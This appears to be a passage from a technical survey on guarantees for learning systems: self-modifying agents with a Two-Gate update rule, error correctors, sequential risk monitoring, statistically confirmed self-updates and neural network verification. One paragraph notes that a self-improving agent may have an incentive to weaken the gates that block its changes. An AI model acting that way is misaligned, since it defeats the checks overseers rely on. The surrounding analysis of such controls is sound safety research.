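An adaptive controller adjusts the parameters of a fixed formula. A software agent could also change the formula itself, for example by adding a memory, a new tool or another network layer. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* when such an agent can still learn with a guarantee that holds for every distribution of data.

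The agent has a utility, a score for its current state that it calculates from finite evidence such as test results. It makes a change to itself if it can prove that the change would immediately raise this score. Each version of the agent has its own hypothesis class, and the reachable envelope is the union of all the hypothesis classes the agent could reach by following this rule.

The main theorem is that learning with a distribution-free guarantee remains possible if and only if the envelope's VC dimension is finite. This dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the envelope's models can label in every possible way. The proof applies standard theory to the whole envelope instead of to one class. If the VC dimension is finite, uniform convergence covers every model the agent can reach, including the one it finally chooses. If the dimension is infinite, a classical lower bound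 shows that no sample size works for all distributions.

Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree d have VC dimension d + 1. Switching to a faster training method doesn't change the VC dimension, but raising the degree by one increases it by one. If the agent can always raise the degree again when that improves its score, the envelope has infinite VC dimension, even though each version's is finite. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because even versions with only one model each, and so a VC dimension of 0, could together label any set of cases in every way if the series were long enough.

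Their remedy, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a change only if it passes two checks:

- the new model's error on a separate validation set is lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ;
- the new hypothesis class lies inside a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.

Here ε is a margin large enough that, with high probability, every model in the family has a validation error within ε of its true risk. The new model's risk is then at most its validation error plus ε. That is at most the old model's validation error minus (ε + τ), which is at most the old model's risk minus τ. Every accepted change therefore lowers the true risk by at least τ. With τ = 1% and a starting risk of 20%, the agent can make at most 20 changes. It can use the same validation set for all of them because the margin holds for every model in the family at once.

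This margin is very large in practice. For polynomials of degree up to 9 (K = 10), the standard VC bound at 95% confidence gives an ε of 27 percentage points with 10,000 validation cases, so a change must improve the measured error by more than 54 points. With a million cases, the required improvement is still more than 6.6 points. Modern networks have VC dimensions far larger than 10. A rule for approving single updates, rather than everything the agent might ever become, can be much less demanding.

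Finite capacity is also a weaker requirement than it sounds. An agent confined to a computer with one gigabyte of storage can reach at most 2^(8 billion) models, so its VC dimension is at most 8 billion. That satisfies the theorem's condition, but the guarantee would be uninformative without billions of examples. An agent that doesn't meet the condition may still do well on real data, just as networks that can fit random labels do well on photographs. Wang and colleagues accept this, and present the capacity limit only as a condition for worst-case guarantees.

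They also prove that some agents will destroy their own ability to learn in this sense, but the proof makes two strong assumptions, that the agent can always find a change that raises its VC dimension without worsening its fit to the evidence, and that its utility includes a bonus for capacity itself. An agent without such a bonus might also keep increasing its capacity, as the polynomial example suggests, but the theorem doesn't show that it must.

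The remaining assumptions are hard to satisfy when an agent is in use. Training and validation data must be independent samples from one fixed distribution, but an agent that acts on the world tends to change the data it gets. The agent must find the model with the lowest training error in its class, or one close to it. There must also be a reliable way to calculate an upper limit on the capacity of the whole family, which is hard when several parts of the agent change together. The agent must also be unable to weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues note that it may have an incentive to do so, since the gates block changes that would raise its score. A second gate could protect the first, but it would need protection too, and they don't claim to have solved this. The simplest solution is to keep the gates outside the agent's control.

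### Correcting errors without retraining

A more modest way to learn in use is to leave the original model unchanged and add a small rule that catches its known errors. Alexander Gorban, Ivan Tyukin and their collaborators call such a rule an error corrector. Engineers can build a corrector in one step and remove it if it does harm, whereas retraining a large model to fix one mistake is slow and can introduce new ones.

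The corrector describes each case by a list of n numbers, usually taken from the model's internal signals, and treats the list as a point in n-dimensional space. Suppose the engineers have centred and rescaled the data so that every point lies within distance 1 of the origin. If the model makes an error at point x, the corrector flags any later point z for which

x·z > α(x·x),

where x·z is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and α is a threshold such as 0.8. This is a linear rule, and it cuts off the region around x with a flat boundary.

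The rule may also mistakenly flag old cases that the model got right. For an old case y, the condition x·y > α(x·x) rearranges to |x − y/(2α)| < |y|/(2α), so the rule flags y only if the error x lies inside a ball of radius at most 1/(2α). In n dimensions, that ball fills at most (1/(2α))ⁿ of the unit ball. If the error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the unit ball, the probability that the rule flags at least one of M old cases is at most M/(2α)ⁿ.

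For α = 0.8 and a 99% chance of disturbing no old case, 20 dimensions allow 121 old cases, and 100 dimensions allow 2.6 × 10¹⁸. Results of this kind are called stochastic separation theorems. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) also proves that if 2.7 million points are drawn uniformly from a 100-dimensional ball, there is a better than 99% chance that every point can be separated from all the others by its own linear rule.

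The same geometry limits how useful a correction is. If the next error is another random point, the rule for the first error almost certainly won't flag it. A corrector can prevent new errors only if they resemble old ones, that is, if errors form clusters.

Clusters, however, break the theorem's main condition, that no small region contains a large share of the probability. Suppose the filter misclassifies only one of a hundred nearly identical messages. All hundred points give almost the same value of x·z, so a rule that flags the error also flags the 99 correct results. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018) adds that the effective dimension of data can be much lower than the number of coordinates, so data made up of 400 internal signals may not have the geometry of 400 dimensions.

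*High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory from separating points to separating whole clusters. For clusters of radius 0.1 and α = 0.9, one version of the theorem allows a new cluster to be separated from about 93,000 others in 100 dimensions, but from only 30 in 50 dimensions. With the same α, the theorem gives no useful guarantee in any number of dimensions if the radius exceeds about 0.16. It also never separates an error from right answers within the same cluster.

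### Correctors on photographs and pottery

Gorban and colleagues tested a system of ten correctors, one for each cluster, on a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs into nine classes with 73% accuracy on test images. The correctors used 20 dimensions and flagged about 70% of the network's errors, along with about 30% of its correct answers. If the system withheld every flagged answer, it would answer about 59% of the images and get about 86% of those right. That is a real improvement, but a company should compare it with withholding the answers that have the lowest confidence scores.

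The correctors took little computing time. In a related test, the team taught the system a tenth class, trucks, in 1.32 seconds, compared with about ten hours to train the original network. Adding dimensions did not always help, despite the theorem. With 300 dimensions and 300 clusters, performance collapsed because the engineers had to estimate each 300-number rule from about 170 images. The theorem concerns whether a good rule exists in high dimensions, not whether it can be found from few examples.

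*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version whose guarantee does not require high dimensions or a particular distribution. The method reduces each case to a single score and rejects the model's answer if the score is below a threshold. The threshold is set using known errors, and the guarantee bounds the share of future errors that will get through. This bound depends only on the threshold's position among the known errors and on how many there are, but those errors must be an independent sample that was not used to choose the score.

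They tried this on a network that sorted photographs of broken Roman pottery into five classes. The table shows the share of the network's errors that the corrector let through.

| Class given by the network | Upper bound | Test result | Errors in test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 12% | 75 or so |
| 2 | 43% | 31% | 16 or so |
| 3 | 39% | 58% | 12 |
| 4 | 9% | 4.3% | 400 or so |
| 5 | 46% | 73% | 15 |

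Two of the five classes exceeded the bound. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of test errors. That is plausible for class 3, where a corrector exactly at the bound would do this badly about 14% of the time, but less so for class 5, where the figure is only 3%. Another likely reason is that they used the same images for both steps, because they had too few labelled images to keep a separate set for choosing the scores. As they acknowledge, this violates the theorem's conditions.

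The corrected system was more accurate but answered much less often. The network alone got roughly 42% of the 887 test images right. With the correctors, it answered only 157 and got 108 of those right, or 69%. Tyukin's project at King's College London had already produced a software tool for building correctors in 2022. According to UKRI, several other projects have used the tool successfully, though its exact impact is not yet known.

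Gorban and colleagues warn that as correctors accumulate, later corrections may be less likely to succeed, because each corrector uses up some of the room that high dimensions provide. They recommend retraining the original model from time to time, using labels from the corrected system. Since this produces a new model, the old test results no longer certify it.

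## How can a running system be monitored and its updates approved?

Each update to the messaging company's filter needs its own test, and the risk of approving at least one bad update grows with the number of tests. Suppose every proposed update is useless, and each test has a 5% chance of passing one. The chance that at least one of ten updates passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For a hundred updates, it is 99.4%.

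Monitoring a single unchanged filter raises the same problem, because engineers check its results many times. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They used a bell-curve formula to calculate a lower limit for the share of heads, allowing a 10% failure rate. The formula kept to that rate at any one sample size chosen in advance. But when they recalculated the limit as the tosses came in, it had soon failed at least once in more than 10% of the simulations. Dividing the 10% among the checks restores the guarantee, but makes each check much less sensitive than it needs to be, because successive checks share most of their data.

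### Betting against a hypothesis

An e-process solves this by measuring evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler. Suppose the company wants to test the hypothesis that its filter's error rate is at most 10%. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on each labelled message. Wealth is multiplied by 2.8 when the filter is wrong and by 0.8 when it is right. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the error rate is lower, the gambler loses on average, so high wealth is evidence that the error rate is above 10%.

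| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Wealth | 0.80 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 5.02 | 14.05 | 11.24 | 31.47 |

If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality, 1939). For α = 5%, the threshold is 20, so the company can reject the hypothesis after the seventh message.

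To prove the inequality, suppose the gambler stops betting once their wealth reaches 1/α. No stopping rule can turn a fair or losing game into a winning one, so the gambler's average wealth at any later time is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the wealth has reached 1/α by then is at most α, however long the game lasts.

Being free to stop at any time weakens the evidence. If the company had decided in advance to test exactly seven messages, the probability of four or more errors at a 10% error rate would have been 0.27%. The corresponding figure for the gambler is 1/31.47, or 3.2%.

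The size of the bet, λ, also affects how quickly the gambler detects a problem. In general, the multiplier is 1 + λ(e − 0.1), where e is 1 for an error and 0 for a right verdict, and the example uses λ = 2. If the true error rate is 30%, the wealth takes about 20 messages to reach the limit. At 20% it takes about 110, but with λ = 1.1 it would take only about 67. If the error rate is below about 18%, a gambler using λ = 2 loses almost all the wealth in the long run and will probably never detect the problem. Practical methods therefore adjust the bet to past results or divide the wealth among several bet sizes. Ville's inequality still applies, provided the gambler fixes each bet before seeing its outcome.

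### Alarms for a model in use

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply this idea to a deployed model. They first use held-out data to calculate an upper limit U on the model's original risk. After release, they update a lower limit L on its current risk as each label arrives, and raise an alarm when

L > U + tolerance.

L comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all correct at once with a stated probability. One way to build the sequence is to bet against every possible value of the risk and discard the values against which the bets win a large amount. If U has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong and L has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

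The tolerance separates harmful changes from harmless ones. In a test on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas counted a 10-point rise in error as harmful. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently raise an alarm. Moving the digits within the image did, although to a person it looks like the mildest change.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method's expected detection delay grows as the rise in risk gets smaller. A long period of good results can also add to the delay. When data may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average risk since release. Suppose a filter handles 10,000 messages with a 5% error rate, which then jumps to 20%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average doesn't cross the 10% limit until after another 5,000 messages, even if the company knows every risk exactly.

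Starting a new test at every message removes this inertia but weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm may well come eventually. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ messages, which is 10,000 messages for δ = 0.0001.

A conformal test martingale uses bets based on ranks instead of errors. For each new case, it calculates a p-value, the share of cases so far that look at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so multiplying the bettor's wealth by 1.5 − p is a fair bet. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6, so the wealth grows if cases keep getting stranger.

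This method detects departures from exchangeability, so it can also raise alarms when the model's accuracy hasn't suffered. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model whose patients become younger. Younger patients are well represented in the training data and easier to predict, so the model doesn't need retraining. WATCH reweights the old cases to allow for such a shift, and its weighted martingale tests only for changes the reweighting can't explain. It also runs an ordinary martingale on the inputs alone. If the weighted martingale raises an alarm and the input martingale doesn't, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed, as it would if a new microbe were especially dangerous to children. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that earlier versions of their theory left out a key assumption, which they have since added.

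### Monitoring with few labels or none

Moderators can label only a small share of messages. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label the rest, then corrects for that model's mistakes. Suppose that, judged by the second model's labels, the deployed model has a 9% error rate on the messages moderators didn't label. On the messages they did label, its error rate is 8% by the second model's labels but 11% by the moderators' labels. The corrected estimate is 9 + (11 − 8) = 12%. This estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the second model is, but a more accurate one makes the estimate less variable, so the monitor can raise an alarm sooner.

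Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. On photographs that gradually became noisier, the average risk crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 800. On a language model that began to receive harder questions, the risk crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the second model and an adjustable weight on its labels, the alarm came at step 450. The unlabelled data helped, but most of the delay remained. The default allowed probability of a false alarm was also 25%, so a company that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm. In the language-model test, the measured false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

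Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, do without new labels entirely. Their subject is models that adjust their own parameters to unlabelled data during use, which can prolong a model's useful life but can also ruin it. The monitor flags answers on which the model is uncertain. The error rate equals

share flagged − share flagged but right + share not flagged but wrong.

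Without labels, an operator can observe only the share of messages that the monitor flags. Schirmer and colleagues assume that any increase since the original data in the share of messages flagged despite a right verdict is no larger than the current share with a wrong verdict that the monitor misses. Under this assumption, the error rate is at least the share flagged now minus the share of original messages that were flagged despite a right verdict. If the monitor now flags 30% of messages, and that original share was 4%, at least 26% of current verdicts must be wrong.

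With a total false-alarm allowance of 20%, the monitor detected severe noise in ImageNet photographs within 25 steps for every adaptation method Schirmer and colleagues tested, and raised no alarm on unchanged photographs. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving every photograph the same label. But nobody can check the assumption without labels, and the assumption did not hold at any point in the severe-noise test for a model that did not adapt. In Zhang's test on noisy photographs, where the model also stayed fixed, the label-free monitor raised no alarm. Schirmer and colleagues found that their monitor was not much slower than one with full labels, but said its delays may still be too long where late detection does more harm than a false alarm.

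### Reusing a test set

After an alarm, engineers usually train several replacements and choose the one with the best test score. Part of the winning score is luck, as it was for the coin-tossing filters. If 100 candidates each have a true error rate of 5%, the best will typically have an error rate of about 3.3% on 1,000 test messages.

The damage can be greater when engineers use the test data to build the model. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave each case 10,000 random attributes and a label unrelated to any of them. They selected attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the holdout (test) data. A classifier built from 500 of these was about 63% accurate on the holdout, although no classifier could exceed 50% on new cases.

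One remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the engineers and the test data, or holdout. When an engineer asks for a model's score, the program compares the model's scores on the training data and the holdout. If they are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but it can handle only a limited number of large differences.

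Reusing test sets has often done less damage in practice than this experiment suggests. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But models kept nearly the same ranking, and each point gained on an old test came with more than one point on the new test, whereas damage from reuse should have made later gains smaller on the new tests. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to reuse. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point ImageNet drop to statistical bias in the selection of the new images.

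Leaderboards for language models allow a more direct kind of selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025), examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes on anonymous answers. It reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. If 27 equally good variants have independent errors in their scores, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Votes cast after release can correct this, but only if the leaderboard discards the votes the company used to choose the variant.

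### An error budget for updates

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. According to *Goedel Machines*, it could change its own goals, but only if it could prove that the new goals were better by the standard of the old ones. Nobody knows how to prove such claims about training a neural network. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with a statistical test.

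1. A proposer suggests a change to the current version, such as a different training setting.
2. A cheap screen compares the two versions on a few runs.
3. If the change looks promising, the system freezes both versions and compares them on fresh evidence.
4. The system adopts the change only if this confirmation shows a gain at a preset error level.

A change that does well in screening may have done so partly by luck, so confirming it requires fresh evidence. On a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, one change seemed to add 2.9 points of accuracy in screening but was 4 points worse in confirmation. Luck may not fully explain the reversal, because the confirmation runs also used longer training.

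The error levels are set so that their total across all updates stays within a limit, δ. In a later revision of the paper, one schedule gives the k-th confirmation an error level of δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ = 5%, the first gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these levels never add up to more than δ. By the union bound, the probability of ever adopting a change that brings no gain is at most 5%, however many confirmations take place. Unlike the Two-Gate rule for agents that rewrite themselves, this guarantee needs no limit on capacity, because each update is tested on new evidence.

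The guarantee covers only the chosen measure of performance, so an update with a lower total error rate could still miss more threats. In the first version of the paper, the betting test's formula also wrongly carried the gambler's wealth over from one proposal to the next, so evidence for a good update could help a later bad one pass. In the revision's betting tests, each confirmation starts with a wealth of 1.

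Wu and colleagues have also withdrawn some of their original results. The 2025 version reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, from 30 pairs of training runs. The revision gives 1.5 points for the matched pairs and explains that the larger figure used a different baseline. It also no longer counts two other updates as certified, because the plotted bounds did not support them. Small gains are hard to certify from so few runs. The difference between two accuracies can range from −100 to 100 points, so with 30 pairs and 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires an average gain above 39 points.

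The revision's better evidence comes from programs that approximate integrals, where the true effect of each change is known. At one accuracy setting, 76.5% of runs that used only the screen adopted at least one harmful change, compared with none of the runs that also used confirmation.

### Improvements that the system misses

Wu and colleagues simulated runs of 40 proposed changes to compare the shared 5% error budget with a rule that allowed each confirmation its own 5% error level. Each comparison between two versions gave +1 or −1, and the useful changes had average gains of 0.05 or 0.10. The shared budget reduced the percentage of runs that adopted at least one change without a gain from 3.95% to 0.15%, but it also reduced the average number of useful changes adopted per run from 1.30 to 0.32, out of about 18 proposed. Almost all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect rather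 than harmful ones, so in this case it added little safety while cutting adopted improvements by three-quarters. With larger gains of up to 0.25, the average number of useful changes adopted fell only from 5.36 to 5.03.

The next table shows the probability that a change with a gain of 0.10 passes confirmation with up to 512 comparisons. The last column gives the highest probability that any test could achieve at the same error level.

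| Confirmation | Error level | Betting test | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the problem is the fixed bet, which loses wealth in the long run when the gain is below about 0.1007. Dividing the wealth among six bet sizes did not help within 512 comparisons, and reduced the tenth confirmation's chance of success to 1.7%. Even the best test would usually miss the change by then, so later updates need more evidence. Wu and colleagues prove that in this setting, if each confirmation is limited to a fixed number of comparisons, the system will almost surely stop accepting updates at some point, even if useful proposals keep coming.

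If a company accepts any update that is not much worse than the current version, small losses can add up. Twenty updates that each lose one point would lose 20 points in total. Jean Feng and colleagues studied this gradual decline, known as bio-creep, in 2021. Their approach compares new versions with earlier approved versions as well as the current one.

Fresh evidence is hard to obtain, so the revision also shows how to reuse a fixed pool of test cases. Each confirmation draws cases from the pool at random, with replacement, after the system has frozen both versions. The test remains valid even if the proposer has learned from earlier results on the same pool. However, it certifies only a gain on the pool. A system that keeps learning from the pool can score higher on it without getting better on new messages.

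## What can be proved about every input, and what cannot?

Tests and monitors give the messaging company little protection against someone who keeps editing a blocked threatening message until it gets through. Stopping that person requires a guarantee about every input in some region, including inputs nobody has ever sent. Network verification is the attempt to prove such guarantees from a trained network's weights.

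### A proof for two hidden units

*Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual form of the problem. An engineer gives a program called a verifier the network N, a condition P that picks out the inputs of interest, and a condition Q that describes bad outputs. The verifier searches for an input x that satisfies P and whose output N(x) satisfies Q. If it finds one, it returns SAT (for "satisfiable") and gives x as a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, it returns UNSAT, and the network is safe on every input that satisfies P.

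Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units. Each unit applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the engineers want to prove that y stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. The simplest method, interval propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each layer. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it doesn't account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same x, which prevents them from both being 1.

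Splitting the region into cases gives a tighter answer. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover the whole region, so the property holds. In a larger network, a verifier keeps splitting any case it can't settle, a strategy called branch and bound. The number of cases can grow very fast. Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for all of them.

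Modern verifiers reduce the need to split by recording how each unit depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1 without splitting. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses zonotopes, which similarly represent each unit's value as a centre plus multiples of terms that all the units share, so dependencies can cancel when a later layer adds the units together.

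### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual contest between verifiers. Thirteen tools took part. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like those above with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors. It solved 94% of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

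Verification has become much faster on ACAS Xu, one of the oldest benchmarks. It consists of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on this and four other benchmarks.

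| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

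α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, the largest network, for changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. For transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, 77 of 200 problems remained unsolved, and the larger Llama Guard, also a transformer, has 8 billion parameters.

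The people who propose the benchmarks choose the problems, so the proportions in the table are not rates of robustness. For example, the CIFAR-100 set leaves out images that a simpler method can verify.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The organisers recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. Agate had 955, which its author blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. This perfect score is weak evidence that ACT's proofs are correct, because the organisers count a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's creators had already removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

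The winner also had one incorrect result, on a benchmark built with hidden counterexamples to catch faulty verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect results, even though its developers created it in two months with an AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require each tool to output its proof, so that another program can check it. They also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so an answer very close to a limit can depend on the software that runs the network.

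### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for a region without using the weights. It turns any classifier into a new one that makes many copies of each input, adds random noise from a bell curve to every number in each copy, runs the original classifier on them all, and returns the most common answer.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose there are two classes. If the winning class has a probability of at least p on a noisy copy, where p is above one half, the vote can't change for any input within a distance of

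r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a share p of its area. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The proof considers the worst possible classifier, so it holds however the classifier works. Moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. Of all the regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with the cloud moving towards the boundary. After the move, this region contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the cloud. That share is above one half exactly when d is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p), so the winning class keeps its majority for any move shorter than that.

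Engineers cannot calculate p exactly, so they estimate a lower bound from a sample with the exact binomial method. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies and allows a 0.1% chance of error. For a lower bound of 99%, about 9,930 of the copies must agree. If all 10,000 agree, the lower bound is 99.93%, which gives a radius of 1.60 for σ = 0.5, the largest any classifier can get with these settings.

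Smoothing doesn't require analyzing the network's weights, so it works for much larger networks than verification does. On ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* passes each copy through a 552-million-parameter network that removes noise, then through a 305-million-parameter classifier. But one certified answer takes 10,000 passes, and the certificate covers only the voting system, not the original classifier. Versions for text randomly delete or replace parts of a message instead of adding noise to numbers.

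Adding more noise can increase the certified radius, but it makes the noisy copies of the input harder to classify. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that smoothing performs well at small radii but significantly worse at larger ones.

### Certified accuracy

A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and provably still would after any change within a given distance of the input. The next table gives results for three networks trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN checked them with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The allowed change is the most that each colour value can change, on a scale of 0 to 255, and all the values in an image can change at once.

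| Images | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Training a network to be robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs. The network trained for changes of 8 steps gets 43% of them wrong, whereas the ordinary small Inception network in Zhang's experiment got 14% wrong on the same kind of photograph. Some of the uncertified images may be safe, because the verifier ran out of time on some of them. A wider network for the 2-step task had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3%), and the verifier left 14.3% of images undecided.

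In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that smoothing reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures distance as the sum of the changes instead. At a distance of 3.0 on CIFAR-10, it reports 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table. However, the method is fast because it replaces the network with a linear approximation near each input. Unless that approximation's error also has a proven limit, it seems safer to read the method's figures as estimates.

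### Small perturbations and real changes

An ImageNet photograph usually enters a classifier as 150,528 colour values. A change of Euclidean size 0.5, spread evenly over them, alters each value by 0.0013, about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. Brightening the whole photograph by 1% of the scale moves it a distance of 3.9, almost eight times the certified radius of 0.5. Carlini's certificate therefore protects against someone making tiny hidden changes, but an ordinary change in lighting, such as from a passing cloud, can exceed its radius.

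Researchers can choose regions that match real changes better, but these tend to be small as well. One competition benchmark covers camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees. The verifier uses the range of values each pixel takes over the movement, so it also covers images that no camera position would produce.

Another benchmark, safeNLP, is close to the messaging company's problem. It takes sentences such as medical questions to a chatbot and generates variants with the same meaning by changing characters, words or whole sentences. It converts each variant into 30 numbers and draws the smallest box around each sentence's variants. A small classifier must then give the same answer everywhere in the box. Of 1,080 boxes, α,β-CROWN verified 418 and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any sentence. A proof also doesn't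 cover every sentence with the same meaning, because a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) report in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a complete language model. They found that GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym, so for many sentences there would be no robustness to prove. They instead proved a limit on the difference between one layer of a model and a simpler network that researchers use to interpret it. Retraining the simpler network for one GPT-2 layer reduced this limit by about 90%. But of the 20 most active features that a researcher would use to interpret a sentence, only two or three provably stayed among the most active after synonym changes.

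A region can also be much larger than a ball around one input, if the engineers can say what should hold there. Amir and colleagues had no specification of correct behaviour, so they tested whether networks agreed with each other. They trained 16 networks to balance a pole on a cart, using a track from −2.4 to 2.4. For a track from −10 to 10, they used a verifier to find the greatest possible disagreement between each pair of networks, and repeatedly dropped the networks that disagreed most with the others. Three remained, and all three were among the five that did well on the longer track. The selection worked, but it depends on the hypothesis that good networks agree and bad ones fail in different ways, and networks that share a mistake would also agree.

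### A perfect score with almost half the data unstable

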